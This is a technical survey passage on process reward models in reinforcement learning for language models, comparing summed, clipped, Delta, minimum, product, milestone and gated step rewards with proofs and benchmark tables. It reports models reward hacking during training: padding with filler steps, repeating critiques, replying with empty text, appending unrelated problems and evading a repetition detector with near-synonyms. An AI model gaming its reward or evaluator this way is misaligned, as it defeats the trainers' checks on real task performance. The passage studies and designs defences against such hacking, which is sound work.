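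### An early demonstration

Gao and colleagues tested summed PRM scores by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO on mathematics questions. They then evaluated it on MATH, a benchmark of difficult problems. The reward weighted a correct answer by 5 and the step scores by 1, the same ratio as $\alpha = 0.2$.

| Training reward | MATH accuracy, most likely token each time | MATH accuracy, random sampling |
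|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer plus PRM scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |

The last row gives results after only one of five passes through the training data. Gao and colleagues report this early figure because performance degraded significantly later. Training with the PRM scores therefore left the model performing worse than when it started.

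Response length and step count both rose sharply. Some responses ended in single words or emoji. Another, to a question about a number sequence, began with the empty plan headings described earlier, then shrank to lines such as "Step nothing". It earned a return of 146.42. A correct answer added at most 5 and no step could score above 1, so the response must have had more than 140 steps. Even the lines that the PRM rightly scored low added a little to the return.

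To check this diagnosis, Gao and colleagues altered correct solutions by hand and compared their returns with those of the originals. In one example, a problem about dividing baseball cards, they added nonsense steps such as "Step done" to the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the closing sentence with the answer. When returns were computed by summing PRM scores, the versions with nonsense or a repeated middle step had far higher returns than the original solution.

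They tried two common remedies on the same texts. A length penalty subtracts a constant $c$ for each step, but filler still raises the total whenever it scores above $c$. In the running example, $c = 0.5$ lowers the total for A to 1.16 and brings D well below it. But with fifteen filler steps instead of ten, the wrong answer has the highest total again, at 1.22. Raising $c$ above 0.9 would prevent this, but every sound step would then lose reward too. (The text calls the penalty constant, but the formula in their appendix multiplies it by the step's position. Under that formula, filler eventually stops raising the total, and so do the late steps of a long, genuine solution.) In their tests, solutions with nonsense or a repeated middle step still earned much more than the original under the penalty.

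The other remedy, length normalization, divides each score by the number of steps to give the average. With enough copies of the closing sentence, the altered solution scored higher than the original under both remedies. The dilution formula predicts this result for the average if the closing sentence scores above the rest.

Standardizing the scores, a method from earlier work, only delayed the decline. Accuracy fell from 29.66% after the second pass to 12.36% after the fifth. Training stayed stable only with Gao and colleagues' own remedies, Clip and Delta, which bound the total reward a response can receive.

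### Faults of the scorer and faults of the sum

The training labels partly explain why the PRM gave 0.93 for the single word "Solve". A step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations sampled from a larger model reached the right answer. The larger model can usually still reach the right answer after an empty step that follows a promising start, so that step counts as correct. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would still give high scores to much of the filler.

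Labels that mark filler as bad would fix this fault in the scorer, but not the problem with summing step scores. Even a perfect judge of correctness, which gives 1 to every true step and 0 to every false one, would reward padding. The remarks "102 is an even number" and "102 is greater than 100" are true, so each would earn 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$, twenty such remarks would add 4 to the total, four times the reward for a correct answer. Giving zero to any step that doesn't change the chance of success would help prevent this, as would some limit on the total.

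Giving mistakes negative scores doesn't solve the problem either, because summing the scores then favours safe steps over risky ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show this in *Stop Summation* with a response to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps of the response set out the approach, and the next six carry it out, with an error partway through. The PRM correctly gave the faulty steps negative scores, but summed credit then made the three opening steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely. After many such updates, a model can learn to write only the opening and never attempt the solution. In their experiments, training with summed scores collapsed almost from the start, so they used the lowest step score instead of the sum.

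The model sometimes went to the other extreme and wrote only one step, or none. To keep the model from collapsing to one step, Cheng and colleagues changed how they computed the baseline, which is the average they subtract from the process rewards.

### Step inflation and collapse

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw models move in both directions under different reward formulas. Their PRM writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key, so the verdict took the place of the outcome reward. One of their formulas was

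$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps count as correct and $y$ is the verdict, 1 or 0. A solution in the wrong format received nothing.

Under this reward, the average number of steps rose steadily. One problem was to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After 80 training updates, the model solved it in 19 steps. After 270, it took 39, including remarks such as "Similarly, $97_b$ is another number in base $b$." Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, so the extra steps only made the second one longer. Overall, however, this formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four Rahman and colleagues compared. The other three averaged between 41.13% and 44.0% on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

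The training algorithm can magnify the small gain from splitting. One bad step among 19 lowers the reward by $0.4/19$, or about 0.021, and one among 39 lowers it by about 0.010. Rahman and colleagues trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of solutions to the same problem, here 16, and measures each solution's reward against the group's mean and standard deviation. If all 16 receive the same verdict, then apart from format, only the step fraction distinguishes them, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns tiny differences into large ones.

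*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) merges neighbouring steps with the same judgement into one "thought" and gives it a single reward, so splitting a correct step into ten earns nothing extra. A model might still gain by making a mistake and correcting it, because the correction starts a new correct thought, but only if the reward for a correct thought is larger than the penalty for an incorrect one.

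The opposite behaviour appeared under a formula that Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, which gives each correct step $+1/K$ and each incorrect step $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps. Without a separate penalty on the number of steps, the model learned to put the entire solution inside one pair of step tags. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full reward of $1$, while each of several correct steps earns only a fraction of it.

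That can't be the whole explanation, since $K$ correct steps worth $1/K$ each also add up to 1. The rest comes from the normalization. Before adding up the step rewards, the method subtracts their mean $\mu$ over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. If all $K$ steps are correct, the first step receives a credit of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1/K - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma}.$$

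The method subtracts $\mu$ once per step. If most solutions in the group have ten correct steps, $\mu$ is about 0.1. A ten-step solution then receives roughly zero, and a one-step solution receives about $0.9/\sigma$. Merging was even safer because the PRM typically marked the first part of the merged text as correct. Rahman and colleagues report 41.19% accuracy with this formula and 41.13% with the verdict alone, but they give no separate figure for the runs that collapsed.

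Their most accurate method, at 44.0%, uses the PRM's judgements to decide which steps share the credit or blame for the verdict, and adds no step bonus. In a failed solution, only steps the PRM marks incorrect receive blame. Without a step penalty, this method also led to longer and longer solutions. The PRM found few mistakes in very long texts, so a long failed solution could receive almost no blame.

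Padding could inflate even the final score. When Rahman and colleagues did not restrict the format, the model learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case it answered 2.5 to a question about a morning walk, where the correct answer was 204, then multiplied a matrix by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The PRM gave the whole response a 1.0. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero while the training reward reached its maximum. The fault was in the scorer, and a format rule allowing exactly one answer with nothing after it fixed the problem.

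### Repetition when the bonus has a ceiling

A model may still pad when the bonus is too small to outweigh a correct answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two responses, write critiques of them and choose the better one. For output in the right format, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong,} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right,} \end{cases}$$

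where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critiques are similar enough to a human's and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A wrong choice can never earn more than a right one.

Wang and colleagues first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critiques cover. Adding critiques can't lower recall, and the model learned to write far too many. The training reward rose, but benchmark results got worse. The team then used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. In long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. The process reward rose unreasonably while the outcome reward declined. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for either failure.

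Repeating a matching critique can raise precision, just as filler raises an average. With one matching critique and one bad one, precision is $1/2$. Three more copies of the matching critique raise it to $4/5$ if the scorer counts every copy. As a fix, Wang and colleagues told the scoring model to check first for repeated arguments, which is consistent with this explanation.

The decline in the outcome reward is harder to explain, since the best policy under this formula always makes the right choice. But a model that still makes mistakes can gain reward while losing accuracy. Let $p$ be its chance of choosing correctly and $c$ its chance of earning the process bonus when it does. Its expected reward is $p(1 + \lambda c)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a model with $p = 0.80$ and $c = 0.5$ has an expected reward of 1.20, and one with $p = 0.75$ and $c = 0.9$ has about 1.43. Training that has not yet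 reached the optimum can therefore favour the less accurate model.

Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) encountered padding in *Chart-RVR*, where they trained small models to answer questions about charts. Among other rewards, a correct answer earned 1 point, and so did any response of 150 to 400 tokens. Some models filled the space with blank lines or repeated the same redundant step. For a model that reasons poorly, padding is a much easier way to earn a point than answering correctly. Sinha and colleagues report that such behaviour can cause a sudden collapse early in training from which the model never recovers, but they don't say how far accuracy fell. They changed the length reward, giving half a point from 100 tokens upward so that the model could lengthen its responses gradually, and nothing for responses with more than five newlines in a row.

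Another option is to penalize repetition directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this in an experiment on a problem whose answer is 117. The correct answer earns 1, a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and any other response earns its process score. Because models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit, the reward also subtracts 0.3 from any response that keeps repeating itself without reaching 117. This removes the incentive to repeat steps only if the repetition raises the process score by less than 0.3.

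## The case for capping step rewards without a guarantee

The padded answers won because their bonuses could grow until they outweighed the reward for a correct answer. A trainer can prevent this by keeping each completion's total bonus within a narrow range, even if the bonuses don't cancel. The step rewards may then change which correct solution scores highest, but on this view that hardly matters as long as the highest-scoring completion is still correct.

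### The gap bound

Take a prompt with a 0-or-1 outcome reward and at least one correct completion within the length limit. Suppose the total bonuses of any two completions differ by less than $1/\alpha$. For any correct completion $y_r$ and any wrong one $y_w$, the difference in combined reward is

$$1 + \alpha\,\big[B(x,y_r) - B(x,y_w)\big] \;>\; 1 - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{\alpha} = 0.$$

Every correct completion therefore scores higher than every wrong one, and a policy that maximizes the combined reward produces only correct answers. Preservation is one-way because only the correct completions with the highest bonus remain optimal. In the running example, $\alpha = 0.2$ allows a difference of just under 5. The raw PRM sums, 10.1 for D and 1.8 for A, differ by 8.3 and break the condition.

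A weaker condition is enough if we care only about the optimum. The highest bonus among wrong completions must be less than the highest among correct ones plus $1/\alpha$. If the model can't reach any correct completion, the bonus alone determines which completion is best, but this doesn't lower accuracy because every completion it can reach has an outcome reward of 0.

*SHAPE* (2026) relies on this kind of ordering. Its step reward is a potential difference, but the discount depends on the step's length, so the reward is not strictly potential-based. Ai, Shan and colleagues instead prove that correct solutions always earn more than incorrect ones. Each segment of a solution receives the outcome reward plus $\alpha$ times a term between −1 and 1. Two such terms differ by at most 2, so any $\alpha$ below 0.5 preserves the ordering for single segments, and they used 0.3 in training.

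*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to whole attempts by coding agents. It refines the test result with a self-judgment score between −1 and 1, using one weight for passing attempts and another for failing ones. If the two weights add up to less than 1, every passing attempt outscores every failing one. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a looser approach. It subtracts the average PRM score of a group's wrong answers from each wrong answer's score. Wrong answers then gain nothing on average, but a fluent one can still score higher than the others.

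The bound describes the best completions, but a model in training makes mistakes. Let $W$ be the largest difference between two total bonuses, and let $p(\pi)$ be the accuracy of a policy. If a new policy $\pi'$ earns at least as much combined reward as $\pi$, then

$$p(\pi') \ge p(\pi) - \alpha W,$$

because the expected bonus can have risen by at most $W$. Training can therefore give up as much as $\alpha W$ in accuracy while the reward goes up. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $W = 1$, that is 20 percentage points, which is a lot for a reward that satisfies the gap bound comfortably. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the possible loss but also weakens the guidance. The schedule in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, which lowers the weight to zero partway through training, removes the possible loss in the end for any bounded bonus.

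### The running example under each form

The table gives the combined reward at $\alpha = 0.2$. Clip uses a threshold of 0.8. The milestones add 0.5 the first time a response states 102 and 0.5 the first time it states 97. In the last row, a detector also subtracts 0.5 from the bonus of any response that repeats itself, and we assume it catches both C and D.

| Form | A (correct, short) | B (wrong, short) | C (correct, restated) | D (wrong, filler) |
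|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 1.36 | 0.22 | 1.90 | 2.02 |
| Clip | 1.00 | −0.12 | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| Delta | 1.18 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 1.18 | 0.04 | 1.18 | 0.04 |
| Product | 1.16 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 0.01 |
| Milestones | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Milestones with loop penalty | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

All the capped forms put both correct completions above both wrong ones. They differ in how they respond when the model changes its steps.

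| Form | Padding | Splitting | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | Earns nothing, and costs something if the filler scores below the threshold | Earns nothing for sound steps | Can hide a bad step, or turn several penalties into one |
| Delta | Pays only at the start, if the new first step scores higher | Pays if the first part scores higher than the whole first step did | Pays if the merged first step scores higher |
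| Minimum | Never raises the bonus | Pays only if every part of the weakest step scores higher than the whole | Can hide the weakest step |
| Product | Lowers the bonus | Usually lowers the bonus | Usually raises the bonus |
| Milestones | Earns nothing once the model has collected them | No effect | No effect |
| Loop penalty | Costs something if the detector notices | No effect unless the parts look alike | Can hide a repetition from a detector that compares steps |

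Clip, which Gao and colleagues introduced, replaces each PRM score $r_k$ with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0),$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold. No step can earn more than zero, so steps help a response only by avoiding penalties. The total has no lower limit, however. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, a step that scores 0.2 costs 0.12, and nine such steps cost 1.08, more than a correct answer earns. If the PRM dislikes every correct solution to a hard problem that much, a confident wrong guess in one step becomes optimal. The choice of threshold matters too. At $\eta = 0.95$, every sound step that scores 0.9 loses 0.05, and Clip turns into a charge per step.

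The product has a similar problem with long solutions. Thirty steps that each score 0.9 have a product of about 0.04, so a model gains by writing fewer and larger steps. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) objects that a single bad category can bring a pure product to zero, while in a sum, length can cancel quality. Its own reward is

$$S_u \cdot \prod_{k}(1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + a\ln(N+1)}.$$

Here $S_u$ rewards a high density of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share of steps with one of four kinds of fault, $\lambda_k$ and $a$ are weights, and $N$ measures length. A weight $\lambda_k$ below 1 keeps any one kind of fault from reducing the reward to zero. But $r_k$ is a share, so adding steps that look useful still dilutes a fault, as it would in an average, and the length factor grows only slowly.

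An average also satisfies the gap bound when $\alpha$ is below 1, so the bound does not rule out dilution. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared the average with the minimum on medical exam questions, keeping all other settings the same. With the average, the PRM reward climbed to nearly 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, accuracy rose and stayed above the untrained model's.

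### Milestones and loop penalties

The model can collect a milestone reward only once, for reaching a recognizable point. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that a one-time bonus can still change which route is preferred. For example, a model can solve $17 \times 6 - 5$ by computing $17 \times 5 = 85$ and then $85 + 12 = 97$. This solution is correct, but it gets 0.1 less reward than completion A because it never states 102. The gap bound permits this preference, which may be a problem for a trainer who wants varied solutions.

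Letting the outcome reward replace the milestone rewards, instead of adding to them, avoids even this change. The experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, described above for its loop penalty, does this. A second model checks each response for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.6, and every correct answer earns 1, whatever milestones it passed. All correct answers tie, so the optimal set is the same as under the outcome reward alone. The weights increase because equal weights might train the model to stop after three milestones with a good-enough reward.

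Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, in 10.2% after training on the outcome reward alone, and in 92.2% after training with milestones. This was a single competition problem with milestones taken from its known solution, so the result shows the effect of a nearly ideal step reward. Even when the correct answer earns the most reward, training may not find it. In another run, the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer. Training with milestones then raised its average reward to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can earn. The correct answer was still worth more, but the model never wrote it and so never received the reward for it.

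For agents that change files or settings, software can often check progress directly. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, rerun a task's acceptance tests after every turn and pay a constant $c$ times the change in the fraction that pass. An agent that breaks something it had fixed loses the reward again. If no test passes at the start, the total is

$$R + c\,\Phi_T,$$

where $\Phi_T$ is the fraction that pass at the end. A successful run passes them all and scores $1 + c$, while a failed run scores less than $c$. Every success therefore beats every failure by more than 1, however large $c$ is, and all successes tie. The optimal set is unchanged whenever the task is solvable, even though the potential is not zero at the end. This works because the potential agrees with the outcome reward about which runs are best, which a PRM can't promise.

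On AppWorld, a set of multi-application tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best method using outcome rewards alone. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 0.2 points. Rewards with the same totals have the same optimal policies, but they can train very differently. When Ma and colleagues added each run's total step reward to its score without crediting individual turns, the smaller model completed 65.4% of the tasks, slightly below the 66.3% of ordinary GRPO.

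*HIPIF* (2026) applies a loop penalty when an agent repeats an action and gets the same observation while working on one subgoal. To reduce the risk of reward hacking, it penalizes only steps that the environment's feedback clearly shows to be wrong. This penalty is fairly safe because repeating an action that gives the same result rarely helps. In text, however, a model can repeat itself in different words, and a detector that looks for exact copies will miss it.

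### Delta and the update behind it

Gao and colleagues' other remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. For a response of $K$ steps, the step rewards are

$$\hat r_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1, \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1, \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

They drop the last step's score because they consider the outcome reward sufficient guidance there. In a response with at least two steps, everything cancels except the first score, so the return from the prompt is

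$$\alpha r_1 + R.$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is below 1, this satisfies the gap bound. But the bonus is not constant, so the best policies are those that answer correctly after the highest-scoring first step. Opening with a line like "Understand pattern", which Gao and colleagues' PRM scored at 0.98, would earn a high bonus. A correct response in a single step earns no bonus.

Potential-based shaping subtracts the previous score, whereas Delta subtracts the next one, so the reward for step $k$ depends on the text of step $k+1$. This has an odd effect on training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO credit each step with the rewards from that step onward. Gao and colleagues show that under Delta this credit is $\alpha r_k + R$ for every step before the last and $R$ for the last. They write the resulting update as

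$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(z_k \mid x, z_{<k})\,\big(\alpha r_k + R\big),$$

although by their own theorem the last term should contain only $R$.

Ignoring earlier rewards is harmless only if the current step can't affect them. Under Delta it can, because the reward for step $k-1$ contains $-\alpha r_k$. If we put that term back, it cancels the $+\alpha r_k$ in the credit for step $k$. For responses of at least two steps, the gradient of the expected return is therefore

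$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha r_1 \nabla \log \pi(z_1 \mid x) + R \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(z_k \mid x, z_{<k})\Big].$$

The PRM affects only the first step under the true gradient, but the published update uses it to guide nearly every step through that step's own score. This immediate credit is probably more useful, since a PRM that affected only the first step would help little. However, the published update does not maximize the return that Delta bounds.

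In the running example, the second step receives a credit of 1 in completion A, where it is the last step, but 1.18 in completion C because more steps follow. Both completions have the same return, but the update favours continuing over stopping. The advantage never exceeds $\alpha$ at any one point, so this incentive is much weaker than the one from summed scores.

Accuracy can also fall by more than the bound on the total bonus suggests. Suppose that at each of five steps the model can choose a safer-sounding option that scores 0.8 higher but lowers the chance of success by 0.15. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the higher score is worth 0.16, so the update favours the safer option every time. The chance of success could fall from 0.95 to 0.20, although no completion's total bonus exceeds 0.2.

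Applying Clip first keeps every score at or below zero, so the model can no longer earn more credit by writing another step than by stopping. Gao and colleagues tested this combination in a 2024 ablation with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH.

| Training reward | Accuracy, most likely token each time | Accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
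| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

All four runs completed the full five passes through the data, while the run with raw PRM scores collapsed after one, so capping prevented the collapse. Its benefit over using the outcome reward alone is less clear. The largest gain in the first column is 0.86 points, but with 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, each figure has a standard error of about 0.65 points just from the choice of problems.

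Results for other models support the case slightly. Gao and colleagues compared the combination with the outcome reward on six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With random sampling, the combination scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher on all six. When the models always chose the most likely token, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points. These models are small by current standards, and the experiment now matters mainly as the first careful demonstration that training can be stable with bounded PRM rewards where it fails with summed ones.

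### PURE and the worst step

Cheng and colleagues took the idea of using the minimum from test time. When a PRM chooses among several finished solutions, a common way to rate each one is by its lowest step score. They therefore trained the model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big]$$

and named the method PURE. Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score. The return credited to step $t$ is

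$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it. Later steps receive nothing, so filler after a mistake earns no credit.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues reweight the scores and then sum them as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i.$$

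The temperature $T$ controls how much weight goes to the lowest score. As $T$ approaches zero, the lowest score gets all the weight and the sum approaches the minimum. The paper used $T = 0.1$, which is close to that limit. In the running example, B receives a bonus of 0.201 and D receives 0.207, so ten filler steps gain almost nothing. At $T = 1$, the bonuses would be 0.43 and 0.79, and filler would dilute the mistake much as it does in an average. In a shorter run, average accuracy was 45.6% with $T = 0.1$ and 42.8% with both $T = 1$ and $T = 0.01$.

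In the response about rotating a complex number, summed credit favoured the opening over the solution. Using the minimum instead made all nine steps less likely, with the largest drop at the first faulty step, as intended. In full runs, both versions with summed scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, they averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The versions with the minimum were still stable after 200 steps.

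The main experiments used about 8,000 problems. One version of PURE used only PRM scores, one used only a reward for correct answers, and one used PRM scores on all problems plus the correct-answer reward on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Model | Untrained | PRM scores only | Correct answers only | PRM scores, some answers |
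|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The versions with PRM scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The headline average of 53.3% deserves some caution because it depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which that model scored 82.5% and the other two trained versions scored 60%. Without AMC23, the three averages are 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. On the other two base models, the combined version scores higher than the version rewarded only for correct answers, by 3.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

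One of PURE's own failures, the collapse to a single step, came from a baseline that subtracted an average process reward for every step, so responses with more steps lost more reward. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token, dividing by the maximum length instead of the response's length.

They found no such fix for responses with no reasoning. With PRM scores alone, every run eventually produced replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or empty ones. In the run they plot, this began at step 270. The PRM scores text from left to right, so it gives a harmless first line a high score even if nothing follows. Taking the minimum makes this worse because a response with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. The gap bound cannot prevent this because there is no outcome reward for the bonus to stay below. Adding answers for a tenth of the problems largely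 prevented the failure in practice, although the rest still had no outcome reward.

A different collapse occurred when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards. At step 361, some long and very repetitive responses ended in the right answer, and the answer checker rewarded them. Five updates later, accuracy had collapsed. Repeating a sound step doesn't lower the minimum step reward, so the process reward didn't discourage repetition. They tried giving such responses a reward of 0, but the model learned to repeat itself with near-synonyms, which their detector missed.

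How well the minimum works also depends on what the PRM's scores mean. *SPARE* (2025) found that, for choosing among finished solutions, the minimum and the product of the step scores sometimes did worse than a model that scores only the outcome. The last step's score worked best. *SPARE* attributes the disagreement with earlier work to differences in how the training labels were made.

### Rewards that ignore step boundaries

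Most of these forms respond to splitting or merging because the reward depends on where one step ends and the next begins. We can ask which step rewards do not. Let $f(s, s')$ be the reward for a step that takes the prefix $s$ to a longer prefix $s'$, and suppose the total for a given text is the same however we cut it into steps. Compare two ways of cutting that differ only in whether there is a boundary at $s'$, somewhere between $s$ and $s''$. Their totals are equal, so

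$$f(s, s'') = f(s, s') + f(s', s'').$$

Now define $\Phi(s) = f(x, s)$, the reward for going from the prompt $x$ to $s$ in one step, with $\Phi(x) = 0$. Starting the equation at the prompt gives $f(x, s'') = f(x, s') + f(s', s'')$, and therefore

$$f(s', s'') = \Phi(s'') - \Phi(s').$$

The reward has to be a potential difference. The converse follows by telescoping, and *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) states it as a theorem for robots: the summed progress of a run doesn't change if one inserts more checkpoints along it. (If the boundary is a visible mark such as a newline, adding one changes the text as well, and the potential may react to that.)

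A small change to an ordinary confidence score can produce such a reward. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) pays a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its level after every earlier step. If $\ell_k$ is the log-probability of that answer after step $k$, the reward is

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\big).$$

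The step rewards add up to the highest confidence reached minus the starting confidence, so the potential is the highest confidence so far. Redundant steps earn nothing, and neither does losing confidence and regaining it. The potential depends on where the method measures confidence, but the method splits the text by token count, so the model can't choose the boundaries.

A reward that doesn't depend on where step boundaries fall can still encourage padding. The total is $\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)$, so extra text increases it if that text raises the potential of the finished response $y$. A scorer that always detected filler would prevent this, but giving every finished response the same potential works with any scorer. The reward is then potential-based shaping with the terminal condition.

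## The case for changing the optimum on purpose

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimum of the outcome reward even when that optimum is bad, so some researchers want added rewards to change which behaviour is optimal. An answer check gives the same reward to a sound solution, a bloated one, and one that is right by luck. It also provides no learning signal when every attempt fails. If the check has a flaw, a model can learn to exploit it over several steps.

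In the running example, completion C is bloated because it restates its result three times, but it ties with A. We can add a lucky completion E, which computes $17 \times 6 = 112$ and then $112 - 5 = 97$. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel, so E also earns 1. A trainer who wants to rely on the model's reasoning has good reason to prefer A to both C and E, but no reward that leaves the optimal set unchanged can express this preference at the optimum.

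### Gated rewards

A gated reward pays for good reasoning only when the answer is correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use the formula

$$r = r_v\,\big(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\text{sigmoid}(r_t)\big).$$

Here $r_v$ is the answer check, 1 or 0, and $r_t$ is a score for the reasoning from a separate model, the Thinking Reward Model (TRM). The sigmoid function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. With the paper's value of $\alpha = 0.2$, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. Correct answers therefore always get a higher reward than wrong ones, which is what the gap bound is meant to ensure, but here it requires no condition on the TRM's scores.

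To train the TRM, Zhang and colleagues had seven open models solve 64,000 problems in mathematics and science, and kept only solutions with a verified correct answer. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged these solutions. Excluding wrong answers meant it didn't have to weigh a sound solution with one slip against an illogical shortcut that happened to reach the right answer. It mapped which earlier steps each step builds on, then compared solutions in pairs. It judged whether the overall structure stays on the problem and avoids needless branches, and whether individual steps are valid and free of repetition. It compared each pair three times in each order, and only consistent preferences counted.

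This left 103,000 training pairs. The TRM, which has 8 billion parameters, learned from them by minimizing

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\big(r_t(\text{preferred}) - r_t(\text{other})\big),$$

which pushes the preferred solution's score above the other's. On held-out pairs it agreed with the judge 88.6% of the time.

The table shows average accuracy on five science and general reasoning benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO training. One column shows results with an existing step-level PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, in the same formula.

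| Model | Benchmarks | Untrained | Answer check only | Gated, ReasonFlux | Gated, TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science and general | 10.4% | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 14.6% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science and general | 20.3% | 27.9% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 34.5% | 44.0% | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Science and general | 22.2% | 27.9% | 29.8% | 31.8% |
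| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 16.3% | 20.4% | 23.2% | 24.2% |

Adding the TRM to the answer check raises accuracy by 2.0 to 3.9 points and takes about 11% more computing time on the 7B model. This gain is a little surprising, since the TRM's reward only distinguishes among correct solutions. One likely reason is that when all eight sampled solutions to a problem are correct, the answer check gives them equal rewards, so GRPO learns nothing from them. With the TRM, GRPO can still learn which of the eight has the best reasoning.

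### Why the optimal set does change

Zhang and colleagues also state a theorem that their gated reward preserves the set of optimal policies. The running example contradicts it. Suppose that, after the sigmoid, the TRM gives A a score of 0.9, C 0.5 and E 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.2$, their gated rewards are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.84. Under the answer check, a policy could write any of the three and be optimal, but under the gated reward it has to write A. A policy that is optimal under the gated reward is also optimal under the answer check, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

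The proof treats the bonus as potential-based shaping, with the potential

$$\Phi(s) = \mathbb{1}[r_v = 1]\cdot \text{TRM}(s),$$

where the first factor is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The potential differences telescope, and with a score of zero for the bare prompt they leave

$$\gamma^T\, \mathbb{1}[r_v = 1]\cdot \text{TRM}(y)$$

for a finished response $y$ of $T$ tokens. The terminal condition requires this term to be the same for every finished response. Here it is the score of the response, so what should have cancelled is the entire bonus.

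The potential is also not a function of the prefix. Completions A and B share the prefix $17 \times 6 = 102$, but its potential would have to be $\text{TRM}(s)$ for A, which reaches the right answer, and 0 for B, which reaches a wrong one. The last part of the proof avoids this problem by dropping the factor $\mathbb{1}[r_v = 1]$ and repeating the Bellman argument of Ng and colleagues with $\alpha\,\text{TRM}(s)$ as the potential. This proves the result for a different reward, one that also scores the reasoning behind wrong answers.

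A better proof would not help, because the theorem conflicts with the method's purpose. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues write that the TRM should separate efficient correct solutions from redundant ones. If the optimal set stayed the same, A and C would remain equally good. The reward selects among correct answers, and it does this well enough without the theorem.

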